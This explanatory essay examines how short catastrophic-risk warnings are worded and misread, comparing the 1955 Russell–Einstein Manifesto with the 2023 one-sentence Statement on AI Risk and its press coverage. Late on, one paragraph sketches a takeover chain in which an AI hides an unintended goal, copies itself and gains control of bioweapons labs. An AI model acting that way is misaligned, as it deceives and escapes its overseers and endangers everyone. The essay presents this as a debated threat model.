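# How short public warnings of catastrophic risk are worded and understood

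## What is a short risk statement, and how can it be misread?

A risk statement is a short public text in which named people say that a danger exists and how seriously to take it. Scientists have issued such texts since the early nuclear age. Some are a page or two long, like the 1955 manifesto named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein. Others are a single sentence, like the 22-word statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence. The signers are usually experts or famous people, and most readers can judge a statement only by its wording and who signed it.

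A short risk statement can have up to seven parts: the danger, its likelihood, its severity, its timing, a comparison with another danger, a requested action, and the signers. Almost none includes all seven in full. Suppose three engineers write to a local newspaper, "The dam above the town could fail, and the council should treat this as seriously as fire." They name a danger, compare it with another, make a request, and sign. Their only indication of likelihood is the word "could". They don't say when the dam might fail, how many houses would flood, or what the council would do if it took the danger seriously.

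People may have good reasons to keep a warning short. An editor may have offered them only two lines. Or they may agree that a dam is unsafe but disagree about the remedy, so any sentence about the remedy would lose them a signature. Each added point gives possible signers one more thing to object to, so a statement meant for many signers tends to say little.

### How readers fill the gaps

Someone asks whether you have done the washing-up, and you answer, "I've done the plates." They conclude that the pans are still dirty, although you did not say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* defines an implicature, such as this one, as meaning or suggesting one thing by saying something else, or as the thing so suggested. The philosopher H. P. Grice explained that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and will give them as much relevant information as they need, so your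 listener assumes you would have mentioned the pans if they were clean.

Readers of the dam letter do the same. One reasons that three engineers would not write to a newspaper about a one-in-a-million chance, so the chance must be large. Another reasons that the engineers would have given a date if the matter were urgent, so it can wait. Both inferences are sensible, but the engineers wrote neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists verbal efficiency and misleading without lying among the purposes of implicature, and a short warning meant to be efficient can mislead readers by accident.

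A presupposition is an assumption built into a sentence. "Has your cough gone?" presupposes that you had a cough, and you accept the assumption whether you answer yes or no. Philosophers have never agreed on an exact definition; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* reports a number of inequivalent ones since 1952. A rough test is whether the assumption remains when you negate the sentence. "The council has repaired the crack" and "The council has not repaired the crack" both lead the reader to believe there was a crack. A reader who would dispute that claim if someone stated it openly may accept it as background.

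Writers also choose a framing, which can mean two things. They may choose between equivalent wordings of the same fact. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When it was described as resulting in 400 deaths, only 22% did. Writers may also choose which facts to stress. A journalist, for example, can write about the school below the dam or about the cost of repairs. A difference in response can be attributed to wording alone only in the first case. In the second, readers have learned different facts and may be right to react differently.

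### Extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

Specialists distinguish extinction risk from existential risk, though the terms sound alike. Extinction risk is the chance that no humans survive. Existential risk is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term into general use in *Existential Risks* (2002), applied it to outcomes that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". That includes extinction, but also a worldwide tyranny that never ended, even if nobody died in setting it up.

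Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity recovers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Milan Ćirković left the threshold vague, but they counted a pandemic that kills 10 million people as a global catastrophe and excluded an earthquake that kills 10,000. The Black Death was a catastrophe but not an existential one, because Europe's population and prospects recovered.

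Lay readers have little reason to notice these distinctions. In ordinary English, an "existential threat" can be a threat to a football club's survival, and an "existential crisis" is a person's doubt about the meaning of their life. The difference between catastrophe and extinction also depends on a view about the future that many people have never considered. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He argued that the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing everyone also prevents all later generations from existing. Someone thinking about their own family would see little difference between the wars, since the family would almost certainly die in either.

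### Five misreadings

The most obvious way to misread a short risk statement is to misjudge the likelihood it describes. One reader may take "could fail" to mean "will probably fail", while another may think engineers are protecting themselves from blame over a remote chance. For this reason, some institutions, including the UN's climate panel, attach numerical ranges to words that express likelihood. A less visible form of the mistake is dropping a condition when repeating the warning, so that "if the spring floods come, the dam could fail" becomes "the dam could fail".

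Readers can misread the severity of a risk by picturing a different harm from the one the writer meant, usually a more familiar one. They might imagine minor flooding on a high street when the engineers meant several hundred deaths. If the statement doesn't say when the harm could happen, readers assume a date, which might be next spring or after everyone now alive is dead.

A reader may also infer an action that the signers did not ask for. Someone told that the risk is serious may conclude that the signers want to evacuate the town, and people who oppose evacuation may then reject the warning about the dam. Finally, readers guess at the signers' motives, and may decide that the engineers want the repair contract or dislike the mayor. Such a guess is sometimes correct. A wrong guess does more damage than the other four misreadings, because a reader who distrusts the signers has no reason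 to pay attention to anything else they wrote.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Russell had written most of the Manifesto's text before he had any co-signers. On 23 December 1954 he gave a BBC radio talk about the hydrogen bomb to between six and seven million listeners. McMaster University's *Man's Peril* (2019), a critical edition of the talk, traces how he then turned it into the Manifesto by marking up a typescript.

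The wording grew milder between Russell's radio broadcast and the signed Manifesto. On the radio, Russell said the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs "is quite likely to put an end to the human race". In the signed version, Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), such a war "might quite possibly" do so. (Pugwash is the scientists' organisation that grew out of the Manifesto.) Russell ended the broadcast by telling listeners that if they could not forget their quarrels, "nothing lies before you but universal death". In the Manifesto, this became "the risk of universal death". Russell also lowered his figure for the largest feasible bomb from 25,000 times the strength of the Hiroshima bomb to 2,500 times. He may have made these changes partly because he now needed wording that other people would sign.

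The Manifesto ends with a resolution of one 69-word sentence for other scientists and the public to adopt. The resolution is a short risk statement within a longer one, and comparing the two shows what the short version leaves out.

| Part | Whole Manifesto | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | War with hydrogen bombs | Nuclear weapons in a future world war |
| Likelihood | Extinction "might quite possibly" follow such a war | Use of the weapons is certain; no likelihood for extinction |
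| Severity | End of the human race, for most people by slow disease | Threat to "the continued existence of mankind" |
| Timing | "Imminent danger", with no date | None |
| Comparison | The loss of London, New York and Moscow, from which the world might recover | None |
| Requested action | Renounce war; hold a conference of scientists; welcome an arms agreement as a first step | Governments should admit that war cannot serve them and settle disputes peacefully |
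| Signers | Eleven, ten of them scientists | Open to anyone |

The hedge in the longer text applies to what would follow a war with hydrogen bombs. The signers gave no figure or phrase for the chance of such a war, which must be multiplied by the chance that the war would end humanity to get the overall risk. With invented numbers, a 10% chance of war in some period and a 30% chance that the war kills everyone make a 3% chance of extinction by that route, but a reader who misses the condition will think the risk is 30%. The word "unanimous" adds to the confusion. The authorities agreed that the end of humanity was possible, and a few lines later the signers wrote that none of them "will say that the worst results are certain", but readers can easily remember this as agreement that humanity would end. The resolution keeps the condition but drops the hedge. It introduces the prediction that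 any world war will be nuclear with the words "in view of the fact that", which treats it as already accepted.

Retellings show some of this drift. In The Spectator's *Television and Radio* (1954), a reviewer of the broadcast wrote that radioactive pollution in any future war would probably extinguish all life on earth, and heard "no loophole". The "probably" is fair to what Russell said on the radio, but "no loophole" overlooks his statement that the experts called the worst results possible, not certain. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* says the Manifesto "permits no less catastrophic alternatives". That fits the Manifesto's starkest question, whether to end the human race or renounce war, better than it fits its hedges. Even copies of the text vary. The Nuclear Museum's copy has "might possibly", without the "quite", which makes the claim weaker.

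Russell expected readers to underestimate the severity. He wrote that the public still thought of destroyed cities, and that the word "mankind" felt "vague and abstract", so people did not realise that they and their grandchildren were in danger. He could do less to ensure that readers who understood the severity would agree on what to do about it. In the broadcast he had quoted two retired British air commanders, Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert, on the prospect of general suicide and total destruction. Both men shared his view of how bad a war would be but did not conclude that the weapons should be abolished. The editors at McMaster University point out that both also thought the bomb might keep the peace, and Slessor had called its existence "a reason for real hope and encouragement".

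Russell chose the signers as carefully as the words. According to McMaster University's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, he began by asking Einstein whether they could get "six men of the very highest scientific repute". He approached only scientists, telling Einstein that including others would make it harder to avoid politics. But he did consider the scientists' own politics. Rotblat (1998), a physicist who signed, recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that Russell cared more about balancing left and right than about Nobel Prizes. He invited scientists without the prize from the Soviet Union, China and India, but none of them signed. The only signer from a Communist country was Leopold Infeld, of Poland. Five of the fifteen people Russell proposed to Einstein signed, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. Einstein's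 agreement to sign, dated 11 April 1955, reached Russell just after the news of Einstein's death.

The balance was meant to prevent suspicion about motive, but it made some people suspicious. Time opened its account with a "glowing fan letter" to Russell from the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, and with Russell's remark that he was a noted Communist. In *Taking a Stand*, Nickerson (2013) examined letters from scientists who declined to sign and found that several gave the other signatories as a reason. Manne Siegbahn of Sweden thought that the Eastern side had misused peace resolutions for propaganda. The American chemist Harold Urey told Russell that he disliked Communists from democratic countries, and told the *New York Times* that the statement was futile and that everyone already knew its content. The clearest case is the German chemist Otto Hahn, who was preparing his own declaration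 with the physicist Max Born, who signed both. Hahn found the content of his declaration "very similar" to Russell's, but still refused to sign Russell's because of the Communists on the list.

Other refusals in Nickerson concerned the purpose of a statement. Niels Bohr asked what new information it could contain. Wolfgang Pauli doubted that enough physicists would agree, or that governments would listen if they did. Homi Bhabha did not want to commit himself before his group in India had finished collecting data on the effects of the weapons. Lord Adrian, a physiologist whose warning Russell had quoted on the radio, wanted to remain an impartial adviser. He added that a major war would in any case cause "a complete breakdown of civilization", which "doesn't need scientists to point out". For Adrian, that was bad enough that the case against war did not depend on human extinction.

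Three footnotes record signers' reservations. Joliot-Curie wanted "renounce war" to be followed by "as a means of settling differences between States", which would presumably exclude revolutions and civil wars. He also wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by all and in everyone's interests. The American geneticist Hermann Muller took the reduction of armaments to mean a balanced reduction of all armaments. All three notes concern the proposed action rather than the likelihood or severity of extinction. Joliot-Curie had asked for changes to the text, but Rotblat recalled that Russell would not accept them and that a deputy had to come to London to finish the negotiation. Einstein had died by then and could not consent to new wording, so a dissenting signer could only add a footnote.

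Alexander Haddow, a British cancer researcher, did not sign the statement. He wrote to Russell after the launch that he had been unsure whether to sign when he "could not subscribe to every individual word", and that he now wondered whether he had failed in his duty.

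## Why does the 2023 statement on AI extinction have only 22 words?

Haddow had a page or two of text to agree with, but the signers of the *Statement on AI Risk* had only one sentence. It begins with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", continues with "should be a global priority", and ends with "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023 with a list of signers that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

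The statement has five of the seven parts a risk statement can have: a danger, a severity, a comparison, a weak request and signers. It doesn't give a likelihood or a date.

### How the sentence came about

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor then at Cambridge and now in Montreal. He told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that he was already worried about extinction when he went to study deep learning, the method behind current AI. He had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". For most of his time in the field, he said, the topic was taboo and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Six weeks before the statement's launch, Krueger (2023) asked in a New Scientist article, *Facing AI extinction*, why more experts were not speaking up. He opened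 the article with the White House press secretary, who had laughed when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth.

Krueger told the committee that he "initiated" the statement. The Center for AI Safety credits him with the idea of using one sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus. But a week after the launch, the Center's staff described the text as the Center's own in *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, so he may not have chosen the particular words.

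Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached several of the large AI labs, where some employees signed. The order probably mattered, since an employee nervous about speaking takes a smaller risk by adding a name below Hinton's. More than 350 people had signed by the launch, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile of the Center's director, later put the number above 500.

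The organisers verified signatures by email or through personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They published only the names of people they considered prominent enough, because they thought this would give the list more authority. The length of the list therefore doesn't show how many people agreed with the sentence. The signers came from more than two dozen countries, including Russia, China and India. Russell had sought a similar spread in 1955, with little success.

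### What the drafters wanted from it

The drafters gave two purposes in a four-sentence preamble. One was to help people voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, since doing so "can be difficult". A researcher who would not write an essay about extinction, or would not want to defend every step of its argument, can still sign a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

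The other purpose was to create common knowledge, a state in which people know a thing, know that others know it, and so on. Hendrycks said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". Ten researchers in a laboratory might all worry about extinction, yet each assume that the other nine would laugh at them. They might learn from an anonymous survey that the others worry too, but someone deciding whether to raise the subject at a meeting would still not know who had seen the survey or who would speak up in support. A list of names on the front page of a newspaper removes much of this uncertainty, because the people at the meeting have probably all seen it and can assume that the others have too.

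The drafters wanted everyone to know that many experts take the risk seriously. They were not trying to prove the experts right, which would have taken an argument and much more space. A text short enough for other people to repeat whole suited their purpose better. The president of the European Commission quoted all of it in a speech, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), and the New York Times changed only the punctuation. Russell's text, which was too long to repeat whole, lost some of its hedges in retelling. In their preamble, the organisers of an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, also wrote of creating common knowledge. The blogger Zvi reprinted the preamble in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

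Hendrycks also told Roose that the Center kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific dangers or how to prevent them. It did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". A long list would have diluted the message even if every signer had supported all 30 measures, because a journalist with room for two would have picked two, and readers would have argued about those.

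### The sentence, phrase by phrase

Mitigating a risk means making it smaller or less severe. In a comment reproduced by the newsletter *AI 14 a very good sentence*, the economist Garett Jones called "mitigating" a very careful word, because cutting a small risk in half would count. A signer need not think that the risk is large, or that anyone can remove it. Research, regulation and slower development would all count as ways to mitigate it. "Preventing" would have suggested bringing the risk to zero, and the surest way to do that is not to build the technology, so the heads of three companies that were building it could hardly have signed.

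"The risk of extinction" presupposes that such a risk exists. It passes the negation test, since someone who says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority still grants that there is a risk. The drafters could have written "AI could cause human extinction", which makes the same claim openly and is easier to dispute. With "the risk", signers who have doubts may read past the claim to the word "priority". The phrase has no adjective such as "serious" or "remote", and it doesn't specify whose extinction, though most readers will have assumed it means humanity's.

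The drafters did not explain in their preamble, press release or newsletter why they chose "extinction" over "existential". With the wider term, they could have kept the signers who fear extinction and added people who mainly fear a permanent tyranny run with the help of AI. They seem to have given up this breadth for two reasons. Lay readers could easily have misread "existential", whereas "extinction" is hard to mistake. Extinction was also the topic that Krueger remembered as taboo. "Catastrophic" would have been easier still to sign, but signing it would not have broken that taboo.

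By signing a statement that says only "from AI", signers agree on the source of the danger but not on how it would work. Hendrycks sent a news site his own list of "numerous pathways", including the use of AI to make bioweapons, as Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*. Bengio instead identified four ways in which an AI might come to pursue goals that clash with human interests, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. For instance, someone might tell it to do harm, its designers might describe its goal badly, or it might adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal. A biologist might find the bioweapons danger plausible and the harmful subgoal far-fetched. If the drafters had written "from AI systems that escape human control", they would have told readers much more, but the biologist might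 not have signed.

The statement also leaves unclear whether it refers to today's AI or to AI that doesn't exist yet. In the press release, the Center wrote of "advanced, future AI systems". Those two adjectives would have fitted in the statement, but they might have suggested that the matter could wait. Without them, readers had to guess. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) guessed that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a significant scientific advance.

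Signers of "should be a global priority" agree that the world ought to give the problem attention and resources. The phrase doesn't specify who should act, so the task could fall to governments, companies or the United Nations. It also says "a" rather than "the" global priority, so signers need not rank the problem first. They could therefore sign while favouring very different policies. Roose reported that in the week before the launch, Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues had called for cooperation between the leading companies and an international safety body like the one that seeks to control the use of nuclear weapons. Altman also favoured government licences for makers of the largest models. Krueger, in his later evidence to the Canadian committee, said that one way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and that this would be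 worth doing if necessary. He wanted the issue to be "the number one foreign policy priority of every nation". By January 2026 he had replaced "a global priority" with a much stronger phrase in the title of *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026). Altman would have had trouble signing that version, and Krueger might well have thought a call for licences too weak to be worth making.

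"Alongside other societal-scale risks" puts AI in a group without ranking it, so someone who would put it last in the group can still sign. "Alongside" also reassures people who work on other dangers that nobody is asking them to stop. The statement groups the risks as priorities without comparing their size, but a reader could easily miss the difference. The Center itself blurred this distinction when it headlined its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about magnitude that the signers had not made. "Societal-scale" is looser than "extinction" and has no agreed threshold, so an earthquake or a financial crisis might qualify.

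In the press release, Hendrycks explained why he had chosen pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions in place before AI took people by surprise in the same way. He thought the world had shown that it could cooperate to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Neither reason depends on how many people would die. Readers who saw only the 22 words could not have known his reasons, and in May 2023 the pandemic they knew best was one they had survived. Jones thought that the examples allowed for "a wide range of outcomes". *AI 14 a very good sentence*, written by a signatory, replied that the word "extinction" was "not at all ambiguous about outcomes". Both readings are defensible, but Jones's relies on the end of the sentence and the reply's on its beginning.

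Lazar and colleagues pointed out that climate change was missing. The Center gave no reason in its launch texts, but most likely mentioning climate change would have put off two groups. In the United States, some conservatives would have concluded that AI risk was as exaggerated as they consider climate change to be, and some environmentalists would have resented the comparison of a speculative danger with one that had already begun. Supporters of the statement who debated the point online offered similar explanations. A lack of sympathy among climate specialists can't explain the omission, since the climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben both signed. The words "such as" leave room for other examples, but people who consider climate change the most urgent problem could still take its absence as a judgement on its importance.

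### One per cent and fifty per cent

People who disagree about the size of the risk and how to respond to it can both honestly sign the statement. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI will kill everyone in the coming decades at 1%, and another puts it at 50%. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, eight times the number in the pandemic that Bostrom and Ćirković counted as a global catastrophe. That is enough for the first person to call the risk a global priority. For the second person, the figure is 4 billion. The two would probably disagree about nearly everything that should happen next. The first might want more money for safety research, while the second might want AI companies to stop.

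Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a billion, which means eight expected deaths, could not sincerely rank the risk with pandemics. But the lowest probability at which someone could sincerely sign depends on what they value as well as on what they think will happen. A person who, like Parfit, gives weight to future generations may sign at a much lower probability than a person who counts only people now alive. Readers therefore can't infer even a rough probability from a signature.

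A number would have made the sentence more informative, but experts could disagree about which number to use. For example, five hypothetical experts might estimate the risk at 1%, 3%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

| Wording | Who can sign | What readers learn about each signer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "the risk, which is at least 10%" | Three of the five | It is 10% or more |
| "the risk, which is at least 1%" | All five | It is 1% or more |
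| "the risk" | All five, and experts who refuse to give a number | It is above zero, and high enough for the signer to call it a priority |

One observer, George McGowan, made the same point about the real statement in a comment reproduced in *AI 14 a very good sentence*. He thought it was the strongest wording that all the important signatories would accept, so the signatory with the lowest estimate of the risk set the limit. He was guessing about the negotiations, but any text that needs particular people's signatures would be limited this way. Krueger's estimate would have been far above that limit. In a later interview, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila reports Krueger's view that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

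At least one signer did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier said so two days after the launch, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He explained that he had focused on the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. He thought AI belonged in the same group, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and that spending as much effort on it as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

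Schneier made the kind of mistake that presuppositions tend to cause. He agreed with what the sentence claimed and overlooked what its wording took for granted. The signers of 1955 could put their reservations in footnotes, but Schneier had to use his blog, so a reader who sees only the list of names will count him among the people who fear extinction. One such case among several hundred signers doesn't make the list worthless. But Schneier reads technical documents for a living, and a less careful signer might have misread the sentence in the same way and never noticed.

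### What the omissions gained and lost

The sentence attracted Altman and Krueger, who wanted very different things, and the heads of companies that were racing one another. It's hard to think of a specific proposal in 2023 that would have attracted all of them. An open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on the largest models had more than 1,000 signatures, but Roose noted that few came from the leading labs. The 22-word statement's brevity seems to have helped more with who signed than with how many did, and common knowledge depended on who signed.

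Leaving things out of a statement doesn't always gain signatures. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed by the launch, and neither had any of Meta's leaders. Omitting remedies will not persuade people to sign if they reject the idea that AI could cause extinction. Others may want more content before they sign. Bohr's question to Russell about what new information a statement could contain would have been harder to answer in 2023 than in 1955.

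The drafters put some of the omitted information elsewhere. They began the preamble by mentioning "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", and in the newsletter a week later they listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation. They added that some remedies, such as making developers legally liable for harm, would help with many of these dangers. They could say all this without asking several hundred people to approve it, but the signers had not endorsed the added material, and anyone who came across the sentence in a headline or a speech did not see it.

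At the end of 2023 the Center for AI Safety judged that the statement had put extinction from AI "firmly within the Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. As evidence it cited replies from the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and from Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary who had laughed that spring. Her manner did change, but it is hard to credit the statement alone, since Hinton's resignation and the rapid spread of ChatGPT happened in the same months. The replies were about as general as the statement. Sunak wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Jean-Pierre said that to seize the opportunities of AI "we must first mitigate its risks", which repeats two of the statement's words and leaves out "extinction".

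## What did journalists and critics read into those words?

Most people came across the sentence in a news story, next to a journalist's paraphrase. The word most misrepresented was "alongside", which listed AI with pandemics and nuclear war without comparing the size of the risks. A school can similarly make spelling a priority alongside fire safety without implying that bad spelling is as dangerous as a fire.

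In the New York Times, Roose wrote that the signers wanted AI considered a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". "On a par" means equal, but readers have to decide whether that refers to the likelihood, the number of deaths or the claim on public money. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* said that the statement "compares the risk to that posed by nuclear war". LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (2023) said the experts wanted the risks treated "with the same urgency as nuclear war", which adds a claim about timing. Years later, Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* described the company heads as placing their product "alongside smallpox and thermonuclear exchange". This keeps the statement's word "alongside" but replaces a pandemic most readers had survived with a disease that killed about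 three in ten of the people who caught it.

The stronger claim came from the Center for AI Safety's press release rather than from journalists. Its headline included the words "on Scale with Nuclear War", and further down Hendrycks asked for "the same level of effort" against the dangers of future AI as against nuclear war. "On a par" is therefore a fair summary of what the organisers wanted, but it is stronger than the statement that several hundred people had signed.

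Rishi Sunak changed the comparison again when he told reporters that people would be concerned by reports "that AI poses existential risks, like pandemics or nuclear wars". In his version all three dangers are existential, although no pandemic so far has been. A listener could conclude that AI might end humanity, or that an "existential" risk is one about as bad as COVID-19.

### The headlines of the first week

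The headline closest to the statement was MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023). Headlines further from it included CNN's *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction* (Darcy, 2023) and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, where the missing last word is "hype".

| Writer or outlet | Words in the headline | Misreading it invites |
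|---|---|---|
| Roose, New York Times | "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction'" | Timing: "poses" suggests that today's AI is the danger |
| BBC | "could lead to extinction" | Likelihood: "could" fits any chance above zero |
| Bova, Entrepreneur | "AI's Threat to Humanity" | Severity: the phrase also covers mass unemployment or lost freedom |
| Darcy, CNN | "Are we taking it seriously enough?" | Action: readers may assume the signers wanted some particular new measure |
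| DW | "Top AI executives warn" | Motive: readers will think of people with a product to sell |
| Popular Science | "more of the same hype" | Motive: the writer has made the guess for them |

DW's headline describes only part of the list. The article put Hinton and Bengio at the top and said that most of the rest were academics and businesspeople.

MPR News gave its story a careful headline, but wrote in the first sentence that AI "could soon be smarter and more powerful than us" and that it is "time to impose limits". The signers had given no date and had not asked for limits. The story later includes Hinton's estimate that AI might outperform its creators in "maybe only five years". A reader who looks for a date for extinction and finds none may well take that estimate as one. In its subheading, Popular Science wrote that the signers had proclaimed an "extinction crisis", in quotation marks,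 though the phrase is in neither the statement nor its preamble.

People dropped hedges when they retold Russell's long text. The 22-word statement had none, and journalists added material to it instead, some of it from the organisers. The BBC took a list of disaster scenarios from the Center's website. One was "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines as they do in the film *Wall-E*. The people in *Wall-E* survive, so a reader who took the list as an explanation of the headline would either picture something much milder than extinction or decide that the headline was exaggerated.

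Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed, later complained about the tone of that period. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" in 2023 and 2024, and that a backlash was inevitable. He blames sensational social media accounts in particular, but the headlines suggest that respectable newsrooms also contributed to the sensational tone.

### A warning without a mechanism

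Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, also found that the scenarios didn't fit the word "extinction". In Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, he wrote that the signers he had met, who were many, "certainly mean well", but that they had offered "no tangible scenario" for extinction. Of the Center's eight categories of risk, he found it unclear how any except weaponisation could kill everyone, and the main worry there seemed to be chemical weapons, which international law already bans. He also recalled that at a Senate hearing two weeks before the statement, Altman had to be asked twice for his worst-case scenario and then replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Cristianini concluded that readers were left alarmed, with nothing they could do about it.

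A warning that explains how the catastrophe could happen gives lay readers something to check. If an engineer says that a dam is unsafe because water is seeping under the foundations, somebody can go and look. Without that explanation, the town has to decide whether to trust her.

The signers had thought about how extinction could happen, contrary to what some suspected. Hendrycks had emailed his list of pathways to a news site, and the Center had written up Bengio's four routes to a harmful AI before it published the statement. But someone who saw only the statement would not have learned about these mechanisms from it. Bengio's routes explain why an AI might pursue a harmful goal, but not how it would then kill eight billion people.

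The later debate has been more specific. Richard Seymour, a hostile critic, set out a chain of events in one paragraph of Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026): an AI picks up an unintended goal in training, hides it, copies itself to other systems, and takes control of bioweapons laboratories or pays people to act for it. Seymour then attacked the first link. He thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, so nothing would start the chain. His opponents can answer that a thermostat heats the house whether or not it has goals of its own. I don't expect either side to give way soon, but they can see what they disagree about, and they could not have had this argument from the 22 words alone.

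Cristianini wanted the signers to explain themselves, but Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, doubted the risk itself. A week after the launch, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He borrowed an argument from the investor Marc Andreessen, who had pointed to past panics about new technology, such as the fear that lifts caused brain fever. Ng recommended a website that collects such cases, but it can't show how often alarms are false because its compilers leave out the ones that came true.

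Ng was puzzled, but because he respected Hinton and Bengio, he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and he promised to talk to people who saw a danger and report back. He was a sceptic who started asking questions because of who had signed, which is close to what the drafters had hoped for when they wrote of opening up discussion.

### Tomorrow's doomsday and today's harms

Several critics objected to a timescale that they had read into the statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar and colleagues took "global priorities" to mean the most important and urgent problems, and "risk from AI" to imply "an autonomous rogue agent". They argued that if the signers thought existing systems might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut their data centres at once, and that if the signers thought the danger was further off, more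 urgent harms should come first. The second argument depends on reading "priority" as "urgent", but a pension can be a priority for a thirty-year-old who won't draw it for decades. Still, the reading is natural, and nothing in the statement corrects it.

The best-known version of the complaint was a June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted it with serious discussion of actual risks. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford told the BBC she worried instead about biased automated decisions that nobody can contest, and about misinformation on a scale that would erode public trust. Ng gave the clearest account of how the distraction might work. Regulators who spend time keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions have less time for privacy and competition laws,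 which would cost technology companies more.

Hendrycks replied on Twitter on the day of the launch, MPR News reported, that a society can deal with several dangers at the same time, and that the choice is "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". He added that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. He told the BBC that work on today's problems can help with future ones.

This answers anyone who thinks that concern about extinction rules out concern about bias, but not Ng's point that regulators have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found that warnings of extinction did not draw their attention away from present harms. The statement contains no reassurance for people who work on AI's other harms, so Hendrycks had to supply it afterwards.

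The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was still making this objection in September 2026, despite the reply to it. Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that "Constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse", though he accepted that AI carries many real risks.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price thought that Nature's editors had overlooked a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He and Matthew Connelly first answered the editors in July 2023, in *Nature and the Machines*, and Price made the fuller argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Multiplying the probability by the loss shows why the rule holds. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance of ten million deaths both come to 0.01 expected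 deaths.

Institutions already apply the rule when they assign the burden of proof. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency departments investigate many harmless chest pains because missing a heart attack does so much harm. Courts accept the opposite kind of error and let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Price argues that wrongly dismissing the danger of extinction would be so harmful that the burden of proof falls heavily on whoever wants to dismiss it.

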